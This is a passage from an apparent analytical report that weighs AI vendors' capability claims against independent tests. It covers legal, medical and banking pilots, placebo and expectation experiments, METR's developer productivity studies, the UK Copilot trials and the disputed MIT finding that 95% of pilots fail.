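Suppose ten products would score 75% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and every vendor whose product scores below 75% withdraws. The remaining products will average about 83%. Even if every published score is accurate, a reader who takes them as typical of the market will overestimate the average by about 8 points.

Luck inflates the published scores a little more, as it does when a developer picks the best of several versions. If all ten products had a true score of 75% and chance moved each measured score by about 3 points, the published scores would average about 77.4%.

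The buyers in Grossman's model would assume the worst of a vendor that withdrew, but vendors may have innocent reasons to leave, and many buyers never learn who left. Vals AI had some reason to let vendors withdraw, since fewer might have joined otherwise. Artificial Lawyer reports that Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI compared getting everyone on board to a "diplomatic mission".

Naming the vendors missing from the results helps and takes a tester little effort. A stricter rule would let vendors withdraw only before they saw their scores. A vendor that upgraded its product in the meantime could add a note, or pay for a second test and have both results published.

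### Singapore pairs companies with testers

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested systems that organisations were already using, whereas the legal projects tested products on questions written for the test. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the pilot in February 2025 and published the results on May 29.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places. The applications included an airport's virtual assistant, a bank's internal chatbot, an assistant for investigating money laundering and a system that summarised medical reports.

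The foundation tested whole applications because an application can fail even when its model is good. It may search the wrong database, lose part of a document or apply an outdated policy, and none of these faults would change the model's benchmark scores. The right standard also depends on how the application is used. For example, the foundation says people tolerate fewer errors in a clinical application than in a customer service chatbot.

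Deployers and testers therefore had to agree on what to measure before testing began. For summaries of medical reports, a deployer would have to say which omissions matter, since leaving out an allergy is much worse than leaving out a phone number. The tester would then collect reports, including long and contradictory ones, and have doctors compare each summary with its original. If the doctors found no dangerous omission in 300 summaries, the true rate would probably be below 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A 1% rate might be acceptable for a draft that a doctor checks against the report, but far too high for a summary that nobody checks. A chatbot that gives out opening hours would need much less testing.

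The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The AI Verify Foundation also advised deployers not to count on finding suitable test data, to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, and to be careful when using one language model to grade another. These requirements make testing slower and more expensive than running a public benchmark.

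The project has continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on July 7, 2025, and still connects companies with testers, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* explains that the Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines, initially covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack.

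The pilot provides better evidence about how to test applications than about how well they work. Companies that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than others, and one of the sandbox's aims is to lower barriers to adoption. The pilot also was not designed to compare vendors' claims with the test results, so it can't show how inflated those claims were.

### Hospitals and language models

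Medical language models scored impressively on exams well before anyone had tested them much on hospital work. In *MedHELM* (2025), Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks, then tested nine models on 35 benchmarks that covered the whole list. On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored 0.73 to 0.85 at writing clinical notes but only 0.53 to 0.63 at administrative work. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date, but the gap between tasks is still a useful warning to a hospital that plans to buy one system for all its work based on a single score.

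Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organisations, which will test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The office also runs a programme under which companies may treat patients in ways that state law would otherwise forbid.

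#### Utah's staged prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults pay $4.99, answer questions and upload photographs of their faces. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it does not handle severe cases.

Physicians check less as the pilot goes on, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes:

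| Stage | Patients | What a physician checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | About 500 more | Prescriptions already issued, in daily reviews |
| 3 | The rest | A sample of issued prescriptions, in weekly reviews |

Before the pilot started, Nolla said that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. These figures are better than none, but agreement is an ambiguous measure because a doctor may accept a reasonable recommendation even if they would have chosen something else. The 96% figure would be stronger evidence if the doctors had written their own plans before seeing the system's, and if Nolla published what happened in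 the cases where they disagreed.

The stages let the state check the claim at limited risk, but the early ones are short. If the physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 600 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.5%. That is reassuring for skin creams but would be much less so for heart drugs. The weekly samples could easily miss a rare problem. If 1% of prescriptions were unsuitable and a physician checked 20 a week, the physician would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one in a given week.

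The physicians who do the checking are also not independent of the company. Fadul belongs to the team that oversees the pilot. Zach Boyd, the state office's director, told KSL that Nolla submits monthly reports with the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also allows Nolla to share data with outside auditors, vetted by the office, to validate its results. Under the agreement, the company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm or suggest in advertisements that the state endorses the product.

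Utah had started an earlier pilot of this kind in January 2026, letting the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions with AI. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot.

The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before the next phase. Officials reminded the board that its role was advisory, but offered to review the data with it, including how often the system and the physicians agreed, and to consult it on later proposals. By October, according to Boyd, board members had helped develop the Nolla pilot.

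Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Utah draft bill of November 24 that draws on the state's experience. The bill would require "meaningful review" for many clinical systems, which means a licensed provider would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient received it. Systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without this review would fall into a separate class. By that definition, Nolla's system gets meaningful review only in its first stage.

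### Hong Kong's sandbox for banks

Bank supervisors have more power over the buyers of AI than most regulators do, because they can inspect a bank and tell it to change how it manages risk. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has used its position to set up the GenA.I. Sandbox with the technology park Cyberport, where banks can test language models under supervision before using them widely.

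Ten banks, including HSBC, Citibank and Standard Chartered, joined the first round of Hong Kong's GenA.I. Sandbox with four technology partners, among them Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. The Hong Kong government's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2024) lists planned uses that include help with loan approvals, suspicious transaction reports and customer checks.

The HKMA published its findings in October 2025. According to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*, 86% of users rated the systems favourably, and users found more than 70% of the AI's credit assessments valuable for reference. HKMA (2025) concluded that the round had "successfully demonstrated the significant opportunities and benefits" of the technology and reported that banks had found and verified practical ways to reduce hallucinations.

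These figures measure satisfaction more than accuracy. A loan officer may like a well-written assessment that contains a wrong number, and the bank may find out only when the borrower defaults. A stronger test would give old loan applications, with the outcomes withheld, to both the system and loan officers, and compare their judgements with what happened. Even on the published measure, up to 30% of the credit assessments were of no use as a reference, a less favourable result than the HKMA's conclusion might suggest.

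For the second round, HKMA selected 27 uses, proposed by 20 banks with 14 technology partners, from more than 60 proposals. Choosing the most promising proposals rather than a random sample is sensible if the aim is to learn what can work, but it means the average bank should expect a lower rate of success. The second round will test whether banks can use one AI system to control the risks of another, and HKMA could publish failure rates from it as well as ratings.

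### Who controls the test

The projects differ most in how much control the people with something to sell had over the result.

| Project | Who chose the tasks | Who judged the results | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan sepsis study | Hospital researchers, from real stays | The same researchers | Epic reworked its model |
| Stanford legal study | University researchers | The same researchers | Thomson Reuters opened its tool to them; LexisNexis advertised its lead |
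| Vals legal reports | Law firms | Law firms and academics, blind | A second report without the market leaders |
| Singapore pilot | Deployers, with testing firms | Testing firms and the deployers' experts | Guidelines and a permanent sandbox |
| Utah acne pilot | The company, in a plan the state approved | Physicians working with the company | Less checking at each stage |
| Hong Kong sandbox | Banks, with the supervisor's selection | Largely the banks' own users | A larger second round |

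The two studies in which outsiders both chose the tasks and judged the results found the largest gaps between claims and performance. This is some evidence that vendors' involvement makes tests more lenient, but the comparison is weak. Researchers tend to study products they already suspect, and journals tend to publish striking results. The legal tools also improved quickly after 2024, so the better scores in the Vals reports may reflect better products.

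Financial interests can influence a test even when no one orders a particular result. A hospital that has spent millions on a system would rather not learn that it fails, and its staff know this. Under Utah's agreement, Nolla is responsible for monitoring its own system, so it presumably pays for most of the evidence that will decide whether it can expand the pilot, as it hopes to do. Thomson Reuters said that benchmarks and definitions should be set in partnership with the industry. That can prevent mistakes such as testing a product on work it was never meant to do, but it also gives vendors a say in what counts as an error. Much of the dispute over legal research was about how to define a hallucination.

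Stakeholders can also be biased against a product. Lawyers who bill by the hour and doctors who fear for their jobs have reasons to set a standard no machine could meet, or to grade a machine's answers more harshly than a colleague's. Blind grading removes much of the bias both for and against a product. Registering the questions in advance, as the Stanford team did, prevents anyone from changing the test after seeing unwelcome results.

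It is hard to tell how often these projects change what anyone buys. In reply to the Stanford study, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, wrote that many customers had compared products side by side and chosen Westlaw. If so, they may have seen strengths that the study's 202 questions missed, or they may have tested too few questions to notice the errors. A firm that tries 20 questions on a tool that hallucinates 17% of the time has about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing no hallucinations, and will often see only one or two. It will also miss errors in any answers its lawyers don't take the time to check.

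Large buyers could use their bargaining power to fix much of the selection problem. Thomson Reuters could turn down three requests from a university, but it would find it harder to refuse a hundred law firms that would renew their subscriptions only if it took part in an independent test whose results would be published whatever the score.

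## Experiments and surveys on what people expect of AI

A false claim inflates expectations only if people believe it, and people can also read too much into a true one. Test scores can't show whether either has happened, so researchers have to ask people what they expect and compare the answers with what AI actually does for them.

### Help from an AI that did not exist

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI would help them with word puzzles, but gave them no help. In the second of two online experiments, each participant tried to unscramble 40 words with the supposed AI and 40 without it. The AI supposedly judged their stress from a webcam picture and chose puzzles of a suitable difficulty, but both sets were random.

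The 75 people left after exclusions expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. Their forecast for the AI condition was almost exactly right, but they underestimated how well they would do without it. They therefore overestimated the AI's benefit, expecting it to add 3.3 puzzles when the real difference was 0.2. A survey of only how well people expected to do with AI would have missed this. Afterwards, the participants still rated their performance higher with the AI.

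The first experiment, with 255 people after exclusions, gave a weaker result. Expectations rose among people who heard that the AI would respond to their mistakes, but not reliably among those who heard about the webcam.

In Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, 64 people in a laboratory had to identify letters that appeared for a twentieth of a second. Again no AI was involved, but about half read that they had a reliable AI that had improved earlier users' performance. The others read that the AI was untested, unreliable and risky, and had made performance worse.

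On average, the participants estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the sham AI and 130 without it. They got about 90% right either way. They were 0.7 percentage points more accurate and 7 milliseconds faster with the sham AI, so believing in it may have helped them slightly, but by far less than the 13 extra letters they estimated.

Kloft and colleagues found no reliable difference between people who read a positive description of the AI and those who read a negative one, and concluded that people keep high expectations of AI even after reading negative descriptions. The sample of 64 is too small to be sure of that. On a seven-point scale of expected performance, the average was about half a point higher with the positive description, with a margin of error from roughly zero to a full point. Only 27 participants fully believed that an AI was running.

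### Warnings, labels and sources

A researcher could test whether people discount a developer's claims by showing three groups the same success rate. The researcher would tell one group that the rate came from the developer, tell another that it came from an independent tester, and tell the third nothing about its source, then ask all three what success rate they expected and what they would pay. Kloft and colleagues did not vary the source, but they described an AI as "untested" and "unreliable", which resembles a warning label, and they tested this description again online.

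All 90 people in the online study read the negative description. Of these, 46 had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The other 44 answered the same questions but could continue even if they got them wrong.

| Expectation after reading the warning | Had to understand it | Did not have to |
|---|---|---|
| Extra correct answers with the AI, out of 200 | 3 | 20 |
| Speed with the AI (50 means no difference, 100 much faster) | 61 | 70 |

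Among people who had to understand the warning, the expected gain in accuracy nearly disappeared and the expected gain in speed fell by about half. Nobody in this study read a neutral description, so it can't show how much the warning itself lowered expectations. It does suggest that a small "developer-reported" note under a chart would change few readers' expectations, because many would not take it in.

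Some evidence comes from other products. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and others in which people saw good, neutral or bad ratings of a video game before they played it. Good ratings led players to judge the game more favorably than others did if it met their expectations, and more harshly if it didn't. This fits the theory that exaggeration is risky when customers can soon judge quality for themselves.

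Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. These figures are weak evidence of whether people believe companies' capability claims. People with little trust in a company's decisions may also doubt its benchmark scores, or they may think the company irresponsible and still believe that its product is as powerful as it says.

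### Judging a model by a few answers

People can come to expect too much of a model from their own use of it, even if they ignore every announcement. They usually try it on a few questions and guess from those how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

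For most random pairs of questions, seeing how one was answered did not change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs where it would, and collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks. They used these judgments to predict which questions people would give to various language models after a short trial. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes had serious consequences, people were overconfident about the largest models. As a result, models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

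Vafa and colleagues give a mathematical example of how people can overestimate a model. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. Someone who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may assume that it can do all of mathematics.

Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, but gives the second model everything and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does no harm, the second model is twice as useful. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the first model has a net benefit equal to 100 right answers and the second has none.

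The study is limited because the researchers predicted which questions people would choose instead of watching them use a model, and because both the questions and the models are now old. But readers of a benchmark score make the same kind of guess. Someone who learns, correctly, that a model passed a bar exam may assume it can also keep track of a filing deadline.

### Patients and chatbots

A model can also perform well alone but badly when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned participants to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which was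 mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

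Fewer than 34.5% of the participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in their final answer. Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, so a little under half of them did. Fewer than 44.2% of the chatbot users chose the right action, about the same share as in the group without one.

Information got lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important details. When a chatbot suggested the right condition, it usually suggested wrong ones too, and participants were not good at picking out the right one. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

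The usual tests would not have revealed how often people failed when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which medical problems real people would struggle with.

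The scoring may account for some of the gap between people and models. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had a better chance. The participants were also not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The data are from August to October 2024. Current models are much better and may ask better questions, but a higher exam score alone would not show that they do. A health service that expected patients to do as well as the models did alone would have overestimated patients' success at naming conditions by about 60 percentage points, even though the models' own scores were accurate.

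### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) compared developers' estimates of how much time AI saved them with its measured effect. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). When the study ended, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

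A task that took 100 minutes without AI should have taken 76 minutes with it by the developers' forecast, but it took about 119 on average. The sample was small, and the developers knew their own code very well, which left less for an AI to add. But their mistaken beliefs are striking because they had just done the work.

The slowdown itself is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025 METR began another experiment with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no effect.

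METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

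*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and supports METR's interpretation. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. So the tasks they held back were probably ones where it helps a lot.

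The second experiment changed the estimate for the original developers from 19% slower to 18% faster, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that it left the estimate "essentially unchanged". METR had written of a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to mistake for a slowdown.

METR's experiments provide little evidence about the tools of late 2026, which can do much longer tasks. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. He based this on the company's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before. Other people at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

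How much faster individuals work may also be a poor measure of how much their employer gains. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but code review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster.

### What the public and AI staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked American adults and its own staff largely the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences between the two groups' expectations. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, gives more of the figures and describes the method.

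| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
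| US economic growth in 2030 that the median person's answers imply, in Anthropic's model | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

The size of the gap depends partly on the method. The 10,980 adults had volunteered for an online panel. They could answer "don't know", as 12% to 21% did depending on the question, and the percentages leave those answers out. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap. The 1,334 employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When the polling company repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

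Percentages can make opinions look further apart than they are. Respondents said when they thought AI would be able to do each task, so someone whose best guess was 2029 counted towards the total, but someone who guessed 2031 did not. If the guesses in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, 39% and 91% would mean that the two averages were about five years apart, which is still a large disagreement.

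#### Why the gap does not show who is wrong

The survey compares the staff's beliefs about 2030 with the public's. Because 2030 has not arrived, the comparison cannot show whether the staff's answers are inflated or the public's are uninformed.

Anthropic's employees have some advantages as forecasters because they see models before the public does and use them far more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. But people who expect little of AI are unlikely to join an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in the company's success. Their workplace is also unusually well suited to AI, and their estimates of time saved are self-reports, like the ones that were so wrong in METR's first trial.

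Both groups could also be wrong, or could later disagree about what happened. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 came after the August survey. Some people would already count them as discoveries of Nobel quality, though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, while others would wait for a new drug or a new law of physics.

Other surveys measure whether people expect AI to have good effects rather than how capable they expect it to be. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 73% of AI experts and 23% of the American public are positive about AI's effect on jobs, and 84% and 44% are positive about its effect on medical care. A person may be pessimistic about jobs because they expect AI to be extremely capable, so these answers don't show which group expects more of it.

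#### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have also underestimated AI models by wide margins. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest that included MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it scored about 50%. They had no product to sell, and a company that had promised 50% at the time would have seemed to be exaggerating.

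A sceptic can be right about one announcement and wrong about the trend. For example, o3's disappointing FrontierMath scores in April 2025 were a poor guide to the next 18 months. Rapid progress later does not make an earlier claim accurate, so someone who predicted the trend correctly may still have been wrong about the announcement.

Researchers need questions with near dates and clear answers to learn which group forecasts better. Anthropic's survey asked half of the American adults it surveyed about 2027 instead of 2030 in its questions about the future, so researchers will be able to check some of their answers in little more than a year.

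### Willingness to use AI is not the same as high expectations

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Undergraduates who scored lower on a quiz about AI, for example, were more inclined to use it for their assignments. The research compared people's quiz scores with their willingness to use AI or their past use, and also compared 27 countries. The keenest users were not those who thought most highly of AI's abilities, which suggests that inflated expectations were not what led people to use it.

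In an online sample of 301 people, 64% wrongly predicted that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a large European insurer would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

People who knew less about AI generally rated it as less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did, and feared it more. They were still more willing to use it, which Tully and colleagues attribute to a sense of magic and awe when a machine does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging a joke. For tasks that don't seem to need such qualities, better-informed people were more willing. The researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so some other difference between the groups may be partly responsible, although the link remained after accounting for general knowledge and readiness to adopt technology.

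*Those who know less about AI are more likely to adopt it* (2025), a summary on the website of the publisher, the American Marketing Association, warns that marketing AI as magical may lead consumers to overestimate it. That is plausible, but these findings do not show it, because the people most inclined to see AI as magical rated its ability lower than others did. How much people use a product is therefore poor evidence of whether they overrate it.

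## Evidence on adoption: trials, surveys and enforcement

A company may buy an AI system because it believes the developer's claims, has seen the system work, or has rivals that bought one. Sales figures don't show which reason applied. Companies that buy early may also have keener staff or more money than companies that wait, so they might have done better even without AI. Developers also made bolder claims as their models improved. Wharton Human-AI Research's *GenAI in the Enterprise* reports that about 10% of the executives in its surveys used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) every day in 2023, and nearly 50% in 2025. Announcements may have persuaded some of them, but the models of 2025 were also much more useful.

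A randomised experiment with real buyers could separate the two influences, but the evidence here is less direct. It comes from trials of products that organisations had already obtained, surveys of executives, and legal cases about particular claims.

### The British Copilot trials

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a language-model assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Twelve British government organisations gave it to 20,000 staff from October to December 2024. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days a year.

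The estimate that Copilot saved staff an average of 26 minutes a day comes from a survey near the end of the trial; nobody timed their work. Staff picked a range, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and the analysts used the middle of each range, counting the top one as 60 minutes. The 7,115 people who replied were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. About 2% of them had never used it, while Microsoft's data showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, but 26 minutes is probably too high for the whole group.

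One of the participants, the Department for Business and Trade, did its own study of 1,000 licences. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) reports that about 70% of the licences went to volunteers and 30% to staff chosen at random, which should have made the results more typical. But only 18% of the 300 usable diaries came from the random group. About 300 randomly chosen staff produced 54 of them and about 700 volunteers produced 246, so volunteers were roughly twice as likely to submit a usable diary.

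In the diaries, people recorded each task they used Copilot for during one week, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. As a correction, the department counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | Average hours saved, corrected |
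|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The correction may be too harsh, since extra work can be worth doing. It still shows that people sometimes use a new tool for work nobody needed, which a question about time saved would not show.

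The corrected figures still depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without Copilot. The department therefore watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
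| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Staff wrote in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but when observed, those who used it for this work were slower and less accurate. But so few people did each task that one skilled Excel user could have determined this result. METR's first trial with programmers found a similar conflict between people's beliefs about their speed and their measured times.

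In the usage logs, licence holders at the department averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, they would have had to save an average of about 23 minutes per action. That is possible for a long report, but the saving recorded in the diaries for an email was about 12 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had made anyone more productive. This is weak evidence against a gain, because measuring productivity was not a key aim and the department collected little data on it. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement, but the department interviewed only six of them. Some users said they spent the extra time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. The two reports are compatible, because staff may have saved some time without their departments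 producing measurably more.

#### A comparison with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions, which had also joined the cross-government trial, later compared 1,716 staff who had Copilot with 2,535 who did not. Both groups estimated how long they spent on eight routine tasks. According to *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), Copilot saved its users 19 minutes a day.

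The users had volunteered or been nominated by managers or colleagues, so the analysts had to adjust for differences between the groups. Adjusting for job, grade, age and similar characteristics gave a saving of 10 to 12 minutes. The estimate rose to 19 minutes only when they also adjusted for interest in AI. The department prefers the 19-minute figure because enthusiasts might spend longer on such tasks anyway. But it measured interest after the users had been given Copilot, which may itself have made them more interested. Since this one adjustment raised the estimate by more than half, another could easily change it again.

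The 19 minutes also seem to be an average per task, although the report presents them as a daily total. Estimates for single tasks include 26 minutes a day for searching, 25 for emails and 24 for summarising, which add up to 75. Eight tasks at 19 minutes each would come to about two and a half hours. Yet when the Department for Work and Pensions asked users directly, only 30% said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how they estimate time.

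Of the three studies, only the one that observed 11 people measured time and quality instead of asking about them. But Microsoft promoted the 26-minute saving as "less time on admin, more time delivering what matters", and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the trial highlighted significant productivity gains, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. The Government Digital Service had cautioned that the savings were self-reported and advised readers to consult other research on how reliable such figures are.

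The trials did not compare Copilot's performance with what Microsoft had promised the departments, so they can't show whether the departments expected too much. They do show one sensible way to deal with a vendor's claim, which is to try the product on ordinary staff and publish the results.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, a much gloomier figure that spread around the world in August 2025. They had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. Their report came from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents.

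The 95% appears to come from the last figure in this table:

| Share of organisations that | General-purpose language models | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The main error, as the podcaster Rob Wiblin pointed out, is treating the 95% as failures when most of them had never tried a custom tool. Wiblin (2026) calculates that among those that had run a pilot, 5 in 20, or 25%, succeeded. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, the same calculation gives 40 in 50, or 80%. The report repeats the error in its text by calling the 95% a failure rate for business AI systems.

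The estimate that a quarter of pilots succeeded is also unreliable. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, as Wiblin thinks, about ten of them ran pilots and two or three succeeded. If three of ten succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 7% to 65%. Challapally and colleagues describe their figures only as "directionally accurate" and acknowledge that organisations may have defined success differently.

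Wiblin also thinks the standard for success was extremely high, because a tool had to show a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. But the standard was vague. A tool counted if users or executives had remarked on such an effect, so one enthusiastic manager might have been enough. An appendix defines success differently, as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results. The appendix also warns that six months may be too short to judge complex systems, in which case the success rate would be too low.

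Few people could check any of this at first. According to Wiblin, the report was not publicly available when the story spread, and the link led to a form for requesting a copy. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) gave the sample as 150 executives and 350 employees, far more people than the report gives. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Trap Behind AI Experimentation* repeated those numbers. According to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025), Wharton professor Kevin Werbach noted that the report gives no detail of how it arrived at 95%.

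The report recommends AI agents that learn and remember, and names NANDA among the projects that could help. Kahn mentioned that this might have given the team an incentive to skew its results, but saw no sign that it had. Evidently, a sceptical claim, like a developer's announcement, can come from an interested source, use unclear definitions and rely on data that outsiders can't see.

#### What other surveys found

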